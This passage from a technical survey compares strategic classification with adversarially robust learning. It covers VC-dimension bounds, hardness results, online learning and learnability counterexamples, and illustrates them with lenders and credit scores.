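After m is subtracted, no positive has a preference above zero and no negative has one below it. The remaining problem is adversarial, so the learner can solve it and then raise the resulting cut-off by m‖w‖*. If everyone has r = 1, then m is 1 and nobody has any preference left, so the learner only has to solve the ordinary problem and shift the cut-off, as in the earlier examples. The proof by Sundaram and colleagues uses the midpoint between the two groups' preferences in a similar way. When norms differ between people, each person would need a different shift, which a single cut-off cannot provide.

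If some positives want acceptance more than some negatives do, manipulation can reveal differences that the original features don't show. Suppose a creditworthy applicant and a future defaulter both start at 0, with r = 2 and r = 1 respectively. No classifier could tell them apart if they stayed there, but a cut-off of 1.5 admits only the creditworthy applicant. A learner that relies on such differences may face a very hard search problem.

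Sundaram and colleagues prove this by turning the partition problem, which is NP-complete, into a classification problem. The partition problem asks whether a list of d whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. They construct 2d + 3 people with d features and a common ℓ2 cost, and scale the classifier's weights so that their squares sum to 1. These people's features and preferences force every weight of an error-free classifier to lie between −1/√d and 1/√d. Since the squares sum to 1, every weight must equal one of these two limits. Three of the people also ensure that if each number is multiplied by its weight, the products sum to zero, so the numbers with positive weights have the same total as those with negative weights. For the list 1, 2, 3, the weights 1/√3, 1/√3 and −1/√3 work, because 1 + 2 = 3.

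In this construction, every positive has an r of at least 2 and every negative has an r below 2. Subtracting a number just under 2 from every r again only moves the cut-off, and it leaves everyone wanting their correct label. ERM can therefore be harder when everyone wants their correct label than when they are attackers. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, study users whose interests match the system's and find that standard max-margin losses, which reward a wide gap between the classes, work poorly for them.

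The same construction shows that standard strategic classification is NP-hard when costs differ between people. Dividing a person's r and costs by r does not change what they do, so everyone in the construction can be given r = 1, with differences in r becoming differences in cost. Applicants in the two groups with budgets of 50 and 25 points are also outside the easy cases, because a creditworthy member of the first group has a larger r than a future defaulter in the second. With a single credit score, the lender can still try every relevant cut-off, but this becomes impractical with many features.

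These results concern ERM on the worst possible data, and Sundaram and colleagues leave open whether another algorithm could learn efficiently. In practice, researchers use approximations. In *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024) try to minimise the highest error of any group when groups have different manipulation costs. Their theory assumes a procedure that solves the strategic learning problem. In their experiments with linear classifiers and ℓ2 costs, they replace it with the best non-strategic classifier, shifted to allow for manipulation. Their method still did better on this measure of fairness than learners that ignored manipulation.

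### Where the two problems still differ

Although the two dimensions are equal, a class with a large dimension need not be equally hard to learn from applicants and under attack, as an example from Cullina and colleagues shows. The inputs are points in the plane with whole-number coordinates, each rule in H accepts exactly one point, and a person can change each coordinate by up to 1. Two people, at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both want acceptance. The rule that accepts only (0, 0) lets both in, the rule for (0, 1) lets in only the first, the rule for (1, 0) lets in only the second, and the rule for (1, 1) lets in neither. With d coordinates, the same construction works for d people, so both dimensions are at least d, although the ordinary VC dimension is 1.

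If these people are loan applicants, any of them may be creditworthy, and wanting a loan does not show which of them are. The learner has to find this out from examples, and the number it needs grows with d. Under attack, however, only negatives try to get accepted, so all of these people should be rejected. A learner that is allowed to use a rule outside H can reject everyone without seeing any examples. No rule in H has a lower robust error than this on any population, because an attacker can always move a positive away from the one accepted point.

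The usual proof that learning requires a finite VC dimension relies on a shattered set whose labels the learner cannot predict. That proof works in the general model, where any r can occur with any y, and in standard strategic classification, where everyone has the same r. It fails for attacks because r determines y. A finite dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary, since the improper learners described earlier succeed on some classes whose adversarial VC dimension is infinite. Montasser and colleagues point out that robust learning cannot in general be rewritten as ordinary learning with a modified class or loss.

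Applicants and attackers can also respond differently if the learner chooses its classifier at random. In an example from Sundaram and colleagues, two negative agents start at −1 and −0.8, and two positive agents start at 0.8 and 1. Moving by 1 costs 1. The inner two do not care about their label, and the outer two each value the wrong label at 1.2. Any single cut-off that classifies the inner two correctly is at most 1 away from one of the outer two, who will cross it because the move costs less than 1.2.

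Now suppose the learner announces that, after people have moved, it will toss a coin to choose between cut-offs of −0.3 and 0.3. The negative at −1 could move to −0.3 at a cost of 0.7, but the resulting half chance of acceptance is worth only 0.6. Moving to 0.3 would guarantee acceptance, which is worth 1.2, but would cost 1.3. This person therefore stays put, and by symmetry so does the positive at 1, so the learner makes no errors.

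An attacker who could move by up to 1.2 for free would do so for a half chance of success. Sundaram and colleagues prove that when all permitted moves are free, a random choice among classifiers in H can avoid all errors only if some single classifier in H does too. Replacing an attacker's free moves with costs and a preference of the right size therefore doesn't change the result against a single published classifier, but it can against a random one.

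## How many examples strategic classification needs

Empirical risk minimization with the strategic loss learns any class with finite strategic VC dimension. This dimension stays small for linear classifiers when everyone's costs come from the same norm, and also for separable costs. These results don't settle whether every learnable class stays learnable once people respond to the classifier.

If the strategic VC dimension is infinite, no learner can succeed. As in ordinary learning, for any sample size m there are then 2m people whom the effective classifiers can label in every possible way. Suppose these people are equally common and coin tosses decide their true labels. A learner that sees m examples learns nothing about the labels of the people outside its sample, who make up at least half of the 2m. An improper learner may publish a rule outside H, but that rule still accepts or rejects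 each unseen person once people have responded, so it is wrong about half of them on average. Its average error is therefore at least 1/4, however large m is.

### When each person has at most k possible changes

In *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024) study manipulation graphs of degree k, in which each person can move to at most k other points. They prove that a class of VC dimension d has a strategic VC dimension of at most order d·log(kd), so every learnable class stays learnable when k is finite.

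The proof counts outcomes. Together, n people can reach at most n(k + 1) points, including the points where they start, and a rule's decisions at these points determine who gets in. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label N points in at most about N^d ways. To shatter n people, it must produce 2ⁿ different outcomes. When d is 1, N points have at most N + 1 labelings, so shattering requires

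2ⁿ ≤ n(k + 1) + 1.

If each person has 1,000 possible changes, this holds for n = 13 but fails for n = 14, so manipulation can raise the dimension from 1 to at most 13.

Some increase is unavoidable. Suppose three people each have eight possible changes, numbered 0 to 7, and no two people can reach the same point. H contains eight rules, also numbered 0 to 7, and the binary digits of each rule's number show whom it admits. Rule 5 is 101 in binary, so it accepts only the first person's change 5 and the third person's change 5. No two rules accept the same point, so the VC dimension is 1. But the eight rules admit all eight possible groups of these three people, so the strategic VC dimension is 3, or log₂ 8. With d separate copies of this construction, the strategic VC dimension is at least d·log₂ k.

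Cohen and colleagues show that ERM with the strategic loss needs on the order of (d·log(kd) + log(1/δ))/ε² examples in the agnostic setting. In the realisable setting, ε² becomes ε, up to a logarithmic factor. On the worst classes, no learner can avoid the factor log k. This factor is modest, since raising k from ten possible changes to a thousand only triples log k.

ERM requires knowing where the people in the sample could have moved, but not the rest of the graph. A lender that sees only altered files can obtain unaltered ones by approving everyone for a while, because nobody then has a reason to alter their file. This would be expensive, but PAC learning does not count the errors a learner makes while it collects data.

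### Learning one applicant at a time

In online learning, people arrive one at a time, the learner publishes a rule for each, and the goal is to limit the total number of errors. An adversary can choose who comes next, provided that some rule in H would have made no errors on the whole sequence. The Littlestone dimension L replaces the VC dimension, and is the smallest limit on total errors that a deterministic learner can guarantee when nobody manipulates.

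The effect of manipulation on the number of errors depends on when the learner sees people's features. If it sees the original features before publishing each rule, Cohen and colleagues prove that it can make at most on the order of L·log k errors, and that this order is unavoidable for some classes. If it sees features only after people have moved, a deterministic learner can be forced to make L(k − 1) errors, and Cohen and colleagues give an algorithm that makes at most on the order of L·k·log k.

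A star-shaped graph shows where the factor k comes from. People can move between a central point and any of k outer points. H contains k rules, each of which accepts a single outer point, and one of these rules is correct. Because the learner is deterministic, the adversary can predict its next rule and force an error:

- If the rule rejects every point, the adversary sends a creditworthy person at the centre. Every rule in H would have accepted this person, so the learner finds out nothing.
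- If the rule accepts the centre, the adversary sends a future defaulter at an outer point, who moves to the centre and gets in. This rules out at most one member of H.
- If the rule accepts only outer points, the adversary sends a future defaulter who is already at one of them. This also rules out at most one member of H.

The adversary can continue until one rule is left, which takes at least k − 1 errors. A learner that saw the original features first would make at most one error. It could accept the centre only when someone from there arrived, and reject everyone else until it wrongly rejected a creditworthy person from an outer point, which would reveal the correct rule.

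The halving algorithm, a standard method that follows the majority of the rules not yet eliminated, fails on the same graph. With three or more outer points, the majority rejects every point, so the adversary can cause errors forever by sending creditworthy people at the centre. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) shows this failure and gives a method that makes at most on the order of k·ln|H| errors, where |H| is the number of rules. The bound is useful only when |H| is finite.

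Cohen and colleagues extend the result to infinite classes by running many weighted copies of an ordinary online learner. Their algorithm accepts a point if the copies that accept it hold at least 1/(2(k + 1)) of the total weight. This threshold is low because a creditworthy person needs only one accepted point within reach, and different copies may accept different points. After a wrong rejection, the algorithm splits each copy that rejected everything within the person's reach. It gives each new copy a different one of those points as an example to accept, so one of them gets a correct example. After a wrong acceptance, the algorithm corrects the copies that accepted the point and halves their weight. These copies may hold very little of the weight, so each such error brings the learner only slightly closer to the correct rule.

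The lower bound of order k applies only to deterministic learners. Ahmadi and colleagues also let the learner draw its rule at random. If the learner draws the rule before the person moves, the person can see it but the adversary cannot predict it. Against an adversary that fixes the sequence of people in advance, the number of errors beyond those of the best rule in H then grows only as T^(2/3) for T people, so the average excess per person tends to zero. If the learner draws the rule after the person moves, the excess can grow in proportion to T.

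### A class that stops being learnable

The log k bound gives no finite limit for continuous features, because even a short interval contains infinitely many points. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld looked for a learnable class that stops being learnable under a norm cost, found none, and conjectured in 2025 that none exists. In May 2026, Filmus and colleagues disproved the conjecture with a class of VC dimension 1 on the real line. Its strategic VC dimension is infinite for every r > 0, even though everyone can move up to the same distance r.

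They illustrate the idea with a simpler class, H, for a radius of 1/3. Take three people at 1⅓, 2⅓ and 3⅓, who can reach everything from 1 to 1⅔, 2 to 2⅔ and 3 to 3⅔ respectively. H contains one rule for each group S of these people. For each member of S, the rule accepts one point that person can reach, and all the accepted points have the same decimal part. Its first digit is 1 if S contains person 1, its second is 1 if S contains person 2, and its third is 1 if S contains person 3. All other digits are 0.

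| Group S | Points the rule accepts | Person at 1⅓ | Person at 2⅓ | Person at 3⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| 1 | 1.1 | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| 2 | 2.01 | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| 3 | 3.001 | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| 1 and 2 | 1.11, 2.11 | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| 1 and 3 | 1.101, 3.101 | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |
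| 2 and 3 | 2.011, 3.011 | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| All three | 1.111, 2.111, 3.111 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

Under the rule for persons 1 and 3, for example, the first person moves to 1.101 and the third to 3.101. The second person can't reach either point, because 1.101 is below 2 and 3.101 is above 2⅔. The eight rules produce all eight outcomes, so the strategic VC dimension is at least 3. The ordinary VC dimension is 1, because the decimal part identifies the rule, so no two rules accept the same point.

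The construction works for n people if the decimal part has n digits. It essentially places the binary example from manipulation graphs on a line. Each person can reach 2ⁿ⁻¹ points that some rule accepts, and an interval can hold all of these points however large n is.

Filmus and colleagues get infinite dimension for every radius by putting infinitely many such constructions on separate stretches of the line, one for every n and every range of radii from one power of two to the next. Every radius falls within one of these ranges, so people with that radius can be shattered in groups of every size. No two rules accept the same point, so the ordinary VC dimension is still 1.

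Although no lender would publish a rule that accepts only a score of exactly 1.101 or 3.101, the example shows that a finite VC dimension and simple reachable sets are not enough for a general guarantee. A guarantee also needs some restriction on the form of the rules.

### Rules that can be written as formulas

Filmus and colleagues restrict classifiers and reachable sets to those that can be described by a formula using real numbers, addition, multiplication, exponentials, comparisons and the logical terms "and", "or", "not", "there exists" and "for all". All classifiers in the class must share one formula and differ only in the values of its p adjustable numbers a₁, …, a_p. A linear classifier with two features, for example, has p = 3 because it has two weights and a cut-off. Under these restrictions, the effective classifiers are learnable.

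Manipulation adds only a "there exists" to the formula. A person at x gets in exactly when

there exists y such that y is in N(x) and h accepts y.

The language already allows this phrase, so the effective classifiers can also be written as a formula with the same p adjustable numbers. The proof then uses a 1996 theorem by Wilkie, which implies that any set of real numbers definable in this language consists of finitely many points and intervals.

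The case of one adjustable number a shows why this limits the dimension. The values of a at which a given person gets in form at most B intervals or single points, where the same B works for everyone. For n people, these sets have at most 2Bn endpoints in total. The endpoints and the gaps between them make at most 4Bn + 1 pieces. Nobody's outcome changes within a piece, so the class can produce at most 4Bn + 1 combinations of outcomes, which is less than 2ⁿ once n is large enough (n = 5 when B = 1). With p adjustable numbers, the number of combinations grows at most in proportion to nᵖ, by a 2010 theorem of Johnson and Laskowski.

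The counterexample has no such B. We can treat the decimal part of the accepted points as its adjustable number. Person n gets in when the nth digit is 1. The earlier digits can take 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations, so the values that let person n in lie in 2ⁿ⁻¹ separate places.

A short formula does not guarantee a finite strategic VC dimension if it can refer to whole numbers. Filmus and colleagues show this by adding the fractional part {x} to the language, so that {2.7} = 0.7. For each whole number a, one rule accepts the points y + {√2·a·y} for all whole numbers y other than zero. This class has VC dimension 1, but its strategic VC dimension is infinite for every radius below 1/2. The theorem also does not cover reachable sets that repeat forever, such as all y with |sin(y − x)| ≤ 0.1.

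The theorem still covers most classifiers used in practice, including polynomial classifiers, decision trees of limited depth and neural networks of a fixed size with the usual activation functions. Reachable sets can be balls in any ℓp norm, and they can differ between people if a formula determines them from each person's features. For example, how far an applicant can move could depend on a feature that measures the applicant's resources. By contrast, the infinite dimension that Sundaram and colleagues found for linear classifiers arose because people with identical features could have different norms.

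In the realisable setting, ERM needs at most on the order of

(p·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) + K)/ε

examples, where K depends on the formulas for the class and the reachable sets. The theorem does not say how large K is, because Wilkie's proof gives no way to calculate it. The bound therefore shows how the number of examples grows as ε shrinks, but cannot tell a lender how many borrowers to collect.

Filmus and colleagues obtain explicit bounds for narrower languages. If the formulas use only polynomial equations and inequalities and contain no quantifiers, a method that goes back to Tarski can remove the "there exists" that manipulation adds. In the lender's case, "there exists a score y with x ≤ y ≤ x + 50 and y ≥ a" becomes x + 50 ≥ a. In general, the removal produces many more polynomials, but their number and degree have known limits. With s features, the strategic VC dimension is at most of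 order

p²·s·log D,

where D measures the number and degree of the polynomials in the original formulas. For a network with a million weights, p² alone is a trillion, so this bound establishes that the class is learnable without offering a realistic sample size.

Another explicit bound applies even to formulas with exponentials, provided that their only quantifiers are "there exists" at the start. It covers the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the earth mover's distance between distributions on a finite set. The earth mover's distance is the lowest cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability, so a formula can state that there exists a plan for moving it whose cost is within the budget. The bound grows only with log D, but its other factor comes from general theorems in geometry and is probably far larger than necessary. For formulas that need "for all", the only bound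 is the one with the unknown K. Costs that involve integrals or an infinite-dimensional search for the best plan may fall outside the theory.

### When manipulation makes a class simpler

Manipulation can also lower the VC dimension, and Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld give classes where it falls from infinity to 0. Suppose people in the plane can move up to 0.4, and each rule rejects discs of radius 0.3 around some set of points with whole-number coordinates and accepts everything else. H contains a rule for every such set, so its VC dimension is infinite. But anyone inside a disc can leave it, so every rule ends up accepting everyone. The learner needs no examples because there is only one effective classifier.

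A class that becomes easier to learn in this way may also become less useful. If half the people at the centres of these discs will default, and nobody starts anywhere else, every rule in H has a strategic error of 1/2. Even allowing any rule may not help. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld consider people at the whole numbers on a line, whose labels alternate between positive and negative. Without manipulation, some rule classifies everyone correctly. If everyone can move by 10, no published rule can classify more than about 55 per cent correctly, however much data the learner has.

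Manipulation cannot lower the VC dimension of a class if that dimension is finite and the class is closed under scaling. A class is closed under scaling if enlarging or shrinking any of its rules gives another rule in the class. Given a set of people that such a class shatters, we can enlarge their positions and the rules together until every rejected person is too far from acceptance to move. The class still shatters these people, and manipulation no longer changes any outcome. Polynomial classifiers, polytopes and most neural networks are closed under scaling.

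Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld bound how far the dimension can rise for one of these classes, the rules that accept the inside of a polytope with v corners in d dimensions. Under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, the strategic VC dimension is at most of order v·d²·log v, the same as the known bound without manipulation. Under the ℓ2 norm, each effective classifier is a larger shape with rounded corners, which the proof handles by adding one ball per corner.

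They also studied typical rather than worst cases. They generated random polynomial classifiers of degree 1 to 10 and found the lowest degree that approximated each effective boundary well. Moderate budgets tended to raise this degree, because movement from different parts of a boundary created sharp kinks. With the largest budgets, the degree was higher than the original for simple boundaries but dropped considerably for complicated ones, since much of the original boundary no longer affected anyone. These results describe individual boundaries, so they are only indirect evidence about the VC dimension of a class.

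### When people really improve

If changing a feature also changes the true label, the strategic VC dimension no longer determines what is learnable. In *PAC Learning with Improvements*, Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025) judge a rule by whether people deserve acceptance at the point where they end up. When a rejected person can reach several accepted points, the rule counts as wrong if accepting the person at any of them would be a mistake.

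This can make learning easier than in the ordinary setting. In the lender's example, any cut-off from 600 to 650 is free of errors if applicants who raise their scores to 600 or more really become creditworthy. The lender can use the lowest score at which a past borrower repaid, which is never below 600. If borrowers' original scores are spread evenly from 400 to 800, an eighth of them lie between 600 and 650, so a sample of 23 borrowers gives a 95 per cent chance of an error-free cut-off. In the ordinary setting, a threshold learned from such data normally has some error, however large the sample.

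Even a class of infinite VC dimension can become learnable. If everyone can reach every point, the learner only needs to find one point where acceptance is correct and publish a rule that accepts only that point. Everyone who starts elsewhere moves there and becomes qualified.

Improvement can also make learning harder than gaming does. In an example from Attias and colleagues, people are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and H contains rules that accept two intervals. Only people between 1/4 and 3/4 deserve acceptance, except those at one unknown point b in that range. People in this middle range cannot move, and everyone else can move anywhere. The learner will almost certainly never see b in its sample. If its rule accepts at most a quarter of the population's original positions, it wrongly rejects at least a quarter of the population, all in the middle range and unable to move. If its rule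 accepts more, it has at least an even chance of accepting b or some other undeserving point, and the half of the population outside the middle range could then move there. Either way, the expected error is at least 1/4.

With gaming alone, the same class and reachable sets have a strategic VC dimension of at most 4, so the class would be learnable. The difficulty depends heavily on assuming that people choose the worst accepted point within reach. If they chose at random from the accepted points in the middle range, almost nobody would end up at b.

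Attias and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when the class is closed under intersection, meaning that for any several rules in H, some rule in H accepts exactly the points they all accept. Rectangles have this property, but pairs of intervals do not, because two pairs can overlap in three separate places. The learner chooses the smallest rule that accepts all the positive examples. That rule accepts only points that should be accepted, so nobody can gain acceptance by moving to a point that should be rejected. It errs only by rejecting qualified people who cannot reach a point it accepts. The learner therefore needs at most on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, whatever the reachable sets are.

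## Which learnability results carry over between the two

Every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, whatever the reachable sets are, but some classes of VC dimension 1 are not strategically learnable. Yet the strategic loss never exceeds the robust loss on any example, so it seems that a learner could get a low strategic error by keeping its robust error low.

A learnable class need not contain a good rule. Learnability only means that the learner comes close to the best rule in H, and the best rule can be far worse under the robust loss than under the strategic loss.

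The earlier class for three people at 1⅓, 2⅓ and 3⅓, who can each move by up to ⅓, shows this. Suppose persons 1 and 3 will repay and person 2 will default. The rule that accepts one point within reach of person 1 and one within reach of person 3 has no strategic error. Its robust error is 2/3, because an attacker can move persons 1 and 3 to nearby points that the rule rejects.

No rule in H has a lower robust error than rejecting everyone. Every rule in H accepts only isolated points, so each creditworthy person can reach a point that it rejects, which counts as an error under the robust loss. At best, the rule avoids errors on defaulters, which rejecting everyone also does. H is therefore trivial to learn robustly, without any data, but the result is useless to a lender. The same is true of the full counterexample by Filmus and colleagues, in which every rule accepts finitely many points.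 If coin tosses decide who is creditworthy, the robust theorem allows an error of about one half, which is consistent with the proof that no strategic learner can get its average error below 1/4.

A classifier outside H could do better. One that accepted everything from 1 to 1⅔ and from 3 to 3⅔ would have no robust error. But the theorem compares the learner only with rules in H.

The robust guarantee carries over in full when some rule in H has zero robust error. On the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples then give a strategic error of at most ε, even if the strategic VC dimension is infinite. This condition holds only where gaming is not much of a problem, because a rule with zero robust error accepts all creditworthy people where they start and no defaulter can reach a point it accepts, so nobody has a reason to move. If applicants can add up to 50 points to their credit scores, a cut-off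 can achieve zero robust error only when every defaulter starts more than 50 points below the lowest-scoring creditworthy applicant.

Filmus and colleagues adapted their counterexample from a 2019 one by Montasser and colleagues, which showed that proper robust learners can fail. Swapping acceptance and rejection in the 2019 rules gives the strategic version. Everyone in the 2019 problem deserves acceptance, so an improper robust learner can succeed by accepting everyone. A strategic learner cannot succeed this way, because H contains an error-free rule for every possible labelling of the people, and the sample does not reveal the labels of people outside it.

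Improper learning therefore makes more classes learnable only in the robust case. In strategic classification, ERM succeeds if the strategic VC dimension is finite, and no learner succeeds if it is infinite. Robust learning has no equally simple test. Montasser and colleagues define a robust shattering dimension, the largest number of points that H can label in every way when each point's label must also hold for everything reachable from some input that can move to that point. They prove that robust learning requires this dimension to be finite, but could not show that a finite dimension is enough. According to Hanneke and Shaeiri, later work found an optimal learner for each combination of class and reachable sets, but a conjecture about which dimension determines the number of examples needed is still open.

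### Why majority votes fail for applicants

Robust learners overcome the failure of ERM by taking a majority vote of many rules. When applicants are strategic, the vote can be worse than every rule in it. Suppose an applicant at 600 can add up to 50 points, and three rules accept only 610, only 625 and only 640. Each rule alone would admit the applicant. But at least two of the three rules reject any given score, so the majority vote accepts no score.

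Ahmadi and colleagues found this problem in online learning, where it causes the halving algorithm to fail. The application to bagging below is an inference from their example, not a published result.

The bagging proof starts from a point within a left-out example's reach where the vote is wrong. At least half of the rules must also be wrong there. This still works for defaulters, since the vote errs on them only if it accepts some point they can reach. But it errs on a creditworthy applicant only if it rejects every point the applicant can reach. At least half of the rules reject each of these points, but different rules may reject different points, so there may be no rule that rejects them all. Training on the applicant's own example does not help, because strategic ERM only ensures that the rule accepts at least one of these points.

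The vote can have an error of 100 per cent even when every rule in it has zero error. In the earlier star-shaped graph with three outer points and three rules, suppose everyone starts at the centre and is creditworthy. All three rules then have zero strategic error, so ERM may return any of them. Suppose it chooses according to the remainder when the number of training examples is divided by 3. With a sample of ten, binomial bagging runs ERM on 1,024 subsets and gets the three rules 341, 341 and 342 times. No point is accepted by half of these 1,024 rules, so the vote rejects everyone. This way of breaking ties is contrived, but the robust theorem holds however ERM breaks ties.

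Ahmadi and colleagues consider voting on outcomes instead of points. All three rules admit people from the centre, and only one admits people from any given outer point, so a majority vote would admit only people from the centre. No published rule can do this, because it would have to accept either the centre or an outer point. If it accepts the centre, people from the outer points can move there, and if it accepts an outer point, it also admits anyone who starts there. For the same reason, a strategic learner cannot always use the votes that remove the last logarithmic factor from the bound for ordinary ERM.

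Ahmadi and colleagues' remedy is to accept a point when at least 1/(k + 2) of the remaining rules accept it, where k is the largest number of changes open to anyone. If this vote rejects a creditworthy person, each of the k + 1 points within reach has less than that share of support. These shares add up to less than (k + 1)/(k + 2), so more than 1/(k + 2) of the rules reject the person at every point. Those rules have made the same error as the vote, and the learner can discard them. If the vote accepts a defaulter, at least 1/(k + 2) of the rules accepted the same point, and the learner can discard those.

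Each error removes only a small share of the rules when k is large. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (2024) uses the same kind of vote when no rule classifies everyone in the sequence correctly, and its error bound still grows in proportion to k.

Lowering the threshold would also fix the bagging proof. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that their counting argument works when only a share τ of the rules err at each left-out example, though the bound on the number of such examples rises to the order of (d/τ)·log(2/τ). In the strategic version, τ is 1/(k + 2) and d is the strategic VC dimension, so the bound grows by a factor of about k·log k. A single run of strategic ERM avoids this factor, so voting would usually give a worse guarantee.

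In the robust case, voting removes the log k factor from the number of examples needed, but a lower bound by Cohen and colleagues shows that strategic learners can't avoid this factor on the worst-case classes.

### Counting every forced move as an error

Lechner and Urner make the robust theorem usable by changing the loss. A classifier h has a loss of 1 on a person with features x and true label y if

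h(x) ≠ y, or h(x) = 0 and h(x′) = 1 for some x′ in N(x),

and a loss of 0 otherwise. A creditworthy applicant who has to move to get a loan now counts as an error, even though the lender makes the right decision in the end. Lechner and Urner intend this as a simple way to include the social burden in the loss.

This is the one-sided robust loss described earlier, in which only defaulters move, so the learner no longer has to work out which reachable point a creditworthy person will use. Lechner and Urner prove that an improper learner can learn every class of finite VC dimension under this loss, for any manipulation graph.

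Lechner and Urner adapt the 2019 method, which enlarges the training sample by adding every point an attacker could reach, with the correct label. They add such points only for defaulters. This method would not work for the strategic loss, because a classifier needs to accept only one of the points within a creditworthy person's reach, and the data do not show which one.

The 2026 proof by Hanneke and Shaeiri should carry over as well. For each left-out example that the vote gets wrong, the proof requires a fixed point where the vote is wrong and a rule trained on that example would have been right. For a creditworthy person this point is x itself, and for a defaulter it is any reachable point that the vote accepts. The number of examples needed in the realisable setting would then fall to the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε. This too is an inference, because Lechner and Urner wrote before this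 result.

The limits on proper learning carry over along with the theorem. Lechner and Urner prove that no proper learner succeeds on a certain class of VC dimension 1. They use the 2019 construction but swap the labels so that everyone is a defaulter, because under this loss only defaulters can cause errors by moving.

Proper learning works in many ordinary cases. Each rule in H has a set of people it rejects who could move to a point it accepts. ERM with the new loss succeeds if H and the class of these sets both have finite VC dimension. For linear classifiers with d features and a norm budget, each set is a band just below the boundary, and the class of these bands has VC dimension at most 2d + 2. Hanneke and Shaeiri give a different condition for proper robust learning. For any collection of rules from H, some rule in H must agree with the collection's majority wherever less than a fixed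 share of the collection differs from it.

The new loss can make the lender's decisions less accurate. In an example from Lechner and Urner, people start at 1, 2, 3 or 4 and can move up by one step. Those at 1 and 2 will default, and those at 3 and 4 will repay. With a cut-off of 4, every decision is correct, because people at 3 move up to 4 while people at 2 can only reach 3. But the new loss counts everyone at 3 as errors. With a cut-off of 3, it counts everyone at 2 as errors instead, since they move to 3 and get a loan.

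The learner therefore chooses the cut-off that affects fewer people. If 10 per cent of applicants start at 2 and 30 per cent at 3, it publishes a cut-off of 3. The lender then makes a wrong decision about 10 per cent of applicants, when it could have made none, but spares 30 per cent the effort of moving. Lechner and Urner consider this a desirable result. The result depends on treating a forced move and a wrong decision as equally bad, whether the move takes almost no effort or nearly as much as the loan is worth to the applicant.

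Accuracy can fall by much more. In the earlier example, a defaulter at 0 and a creditworthy person at 1 can each move by up to 1, and a cut-off of 1.5 has no strategic error. Under the new loss, every rule is wrong about at least one of them, because the defaulter can reach the creditworthy person's starting point.

The class from the start of this discussion also becomes learnable only because the benchmark gets worse. None of its rules accepts the three people where they start, so every rule has a loss of 1 on every creditworthy person, and rejecting everyone is again optimal. Lechner and Urner write that discouraging manipulation can make the learning problem less complex, and in this example it does so because the learner gives up on admitting anyone who has to move.

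### One formula for both losses

Restricting the rules keeps the original strategic loss and still allows a shared theory. Filmus and colleagues showed that strategic learning works when fixed formulas describe the rules and the reachable sets, since manipulation adds only a "there exists". The robust loss has the same form. A classifier h makes a robust error on (x, y) exactly when

there exists z such that z is in N(x) and h(z) ≠ y.

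For a defaulter, the formula for robust errors is the formula for strategic acceptance. For a creditworthy person, it contains "h rejects z" instead of "h accepts z", which the language of Filmus and colleagues can express because it allows "not". The label y is one more number in the input. If the formula for H has p adjustable numbers, the formula for robust errors has the same p numbers.

The rest of the argument is the same as before. The number of error patterns that H can produce on n labelled people grows at most in proportion to nᵖ, so the class of robust losses has finite VC dimension. Montasser and colleagues point out that this is enough for robust ERM to succeed. In the realisable setting, the bound on the number of examples has the same form as the strategic one, but with its own unknown constant K.

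The two problems are similar when a lender classifies people by credit score. Suppose people can move their scores by up to 30 points either way, and the lender publishes a cut-off a. A defaulter at 600 causes an error under both losses when a ≤ 630. A creditworthy applicant at 640 causes a robust error when a > 610 and a strategic error when a > 670. Under either loss, each person has one value of a at which the error starts or stops, and changing the loss can only move that value. The cut-offs can therefore produce at most n + 1 patterns of errors on n people. Since n + 1 is less than 2ⁿ for two or more people, both loss classes have VC dimension 1.

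The argument requires one formula that covers every rule in H and another that gives the reachable set of every x, and neither may describe a pattern that repeats forever. Norm balls satisfy the condition on reachable sets. The 2019 class that proper learners cannot learn robustly also uses balls, so it must fail the condition on rules. Its rules reject points chosen one at a time, and no single formula of this kind can describe them all. For a neural network of fixed size with a standard activation function, robust ERM succeeds with enough data, if the learner can compute it.

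The same reasoning covers Lechner and Urner's loss and, if a formula gives the cost of each move, the model of Sundaram and colleagues, in which people can prefer either label. The strength of a person's preference then becomes another number in the input.

This derivation combines results from two papers. The closest published statement appears to be a remark by Filmus and colleagues about rules that accept x only if some function is non-negative at every point within distance r of x. They note that their general theorem covers such rules. Their explicit bounds do not apply directly, because those bounds allow "there exists" but not "for all".

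This restriction is easy to avoid in common cases. Such a rule rejects x when there exists a point within r where the function is negative, and reversing every decision of every rule in a class does not change the class's VC dimension. A robust error already has this form for both labels, since it occurs when there exists a reachable point that the rule misclassifies. If the formulas for H and the reachable sets contain only polynomial equations and inequalities, with no quantifiers, negating them adds none. The explicit bound of order p²·s·log D for s features then also applies to the robust loss, up to a constant factor. This bound is as impractical for large networks as it was in the strategic case.

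The table lists what carries over when the reachable sets are the same in both problems.

| Result | From and to | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| An upper limit on a classifier's error | Robust to strategic | Yes | The strategic loss never exceeds the robust loss |
| Every class of finite VC dimension is learnable | Robust to strategic | No | The best rule may have no strategic error but a high robust error |
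| Every class of finite VC dimension is learnable | Robust to Lechner and Urner's loss | Yes, with an improper learner | Creditworthy people need acceptance only where they start |
| About d/ε examples are enough for an error of ε | Robust to strategic | If some rule in H has zero robust error | Nobody has a reason to move under that rule |
| Majority votes produce good classifiers | Robust to strategic | Only with a lower threshold, at a cost that grows with k | Rules may accept the same person at different points |
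| ERM learns every learnable class | Strategic to robust | No | Some classes require an improper learner |
| Learning requires a finite VC dimension of the class that responses produce | Strategic to robust | No | A constant rule can be optimal even when this dimension is infinite |
| With k possible changes, the worst classes need a factor of log k | Strategic to robust | Only for proper learners | Voting removes the factor |
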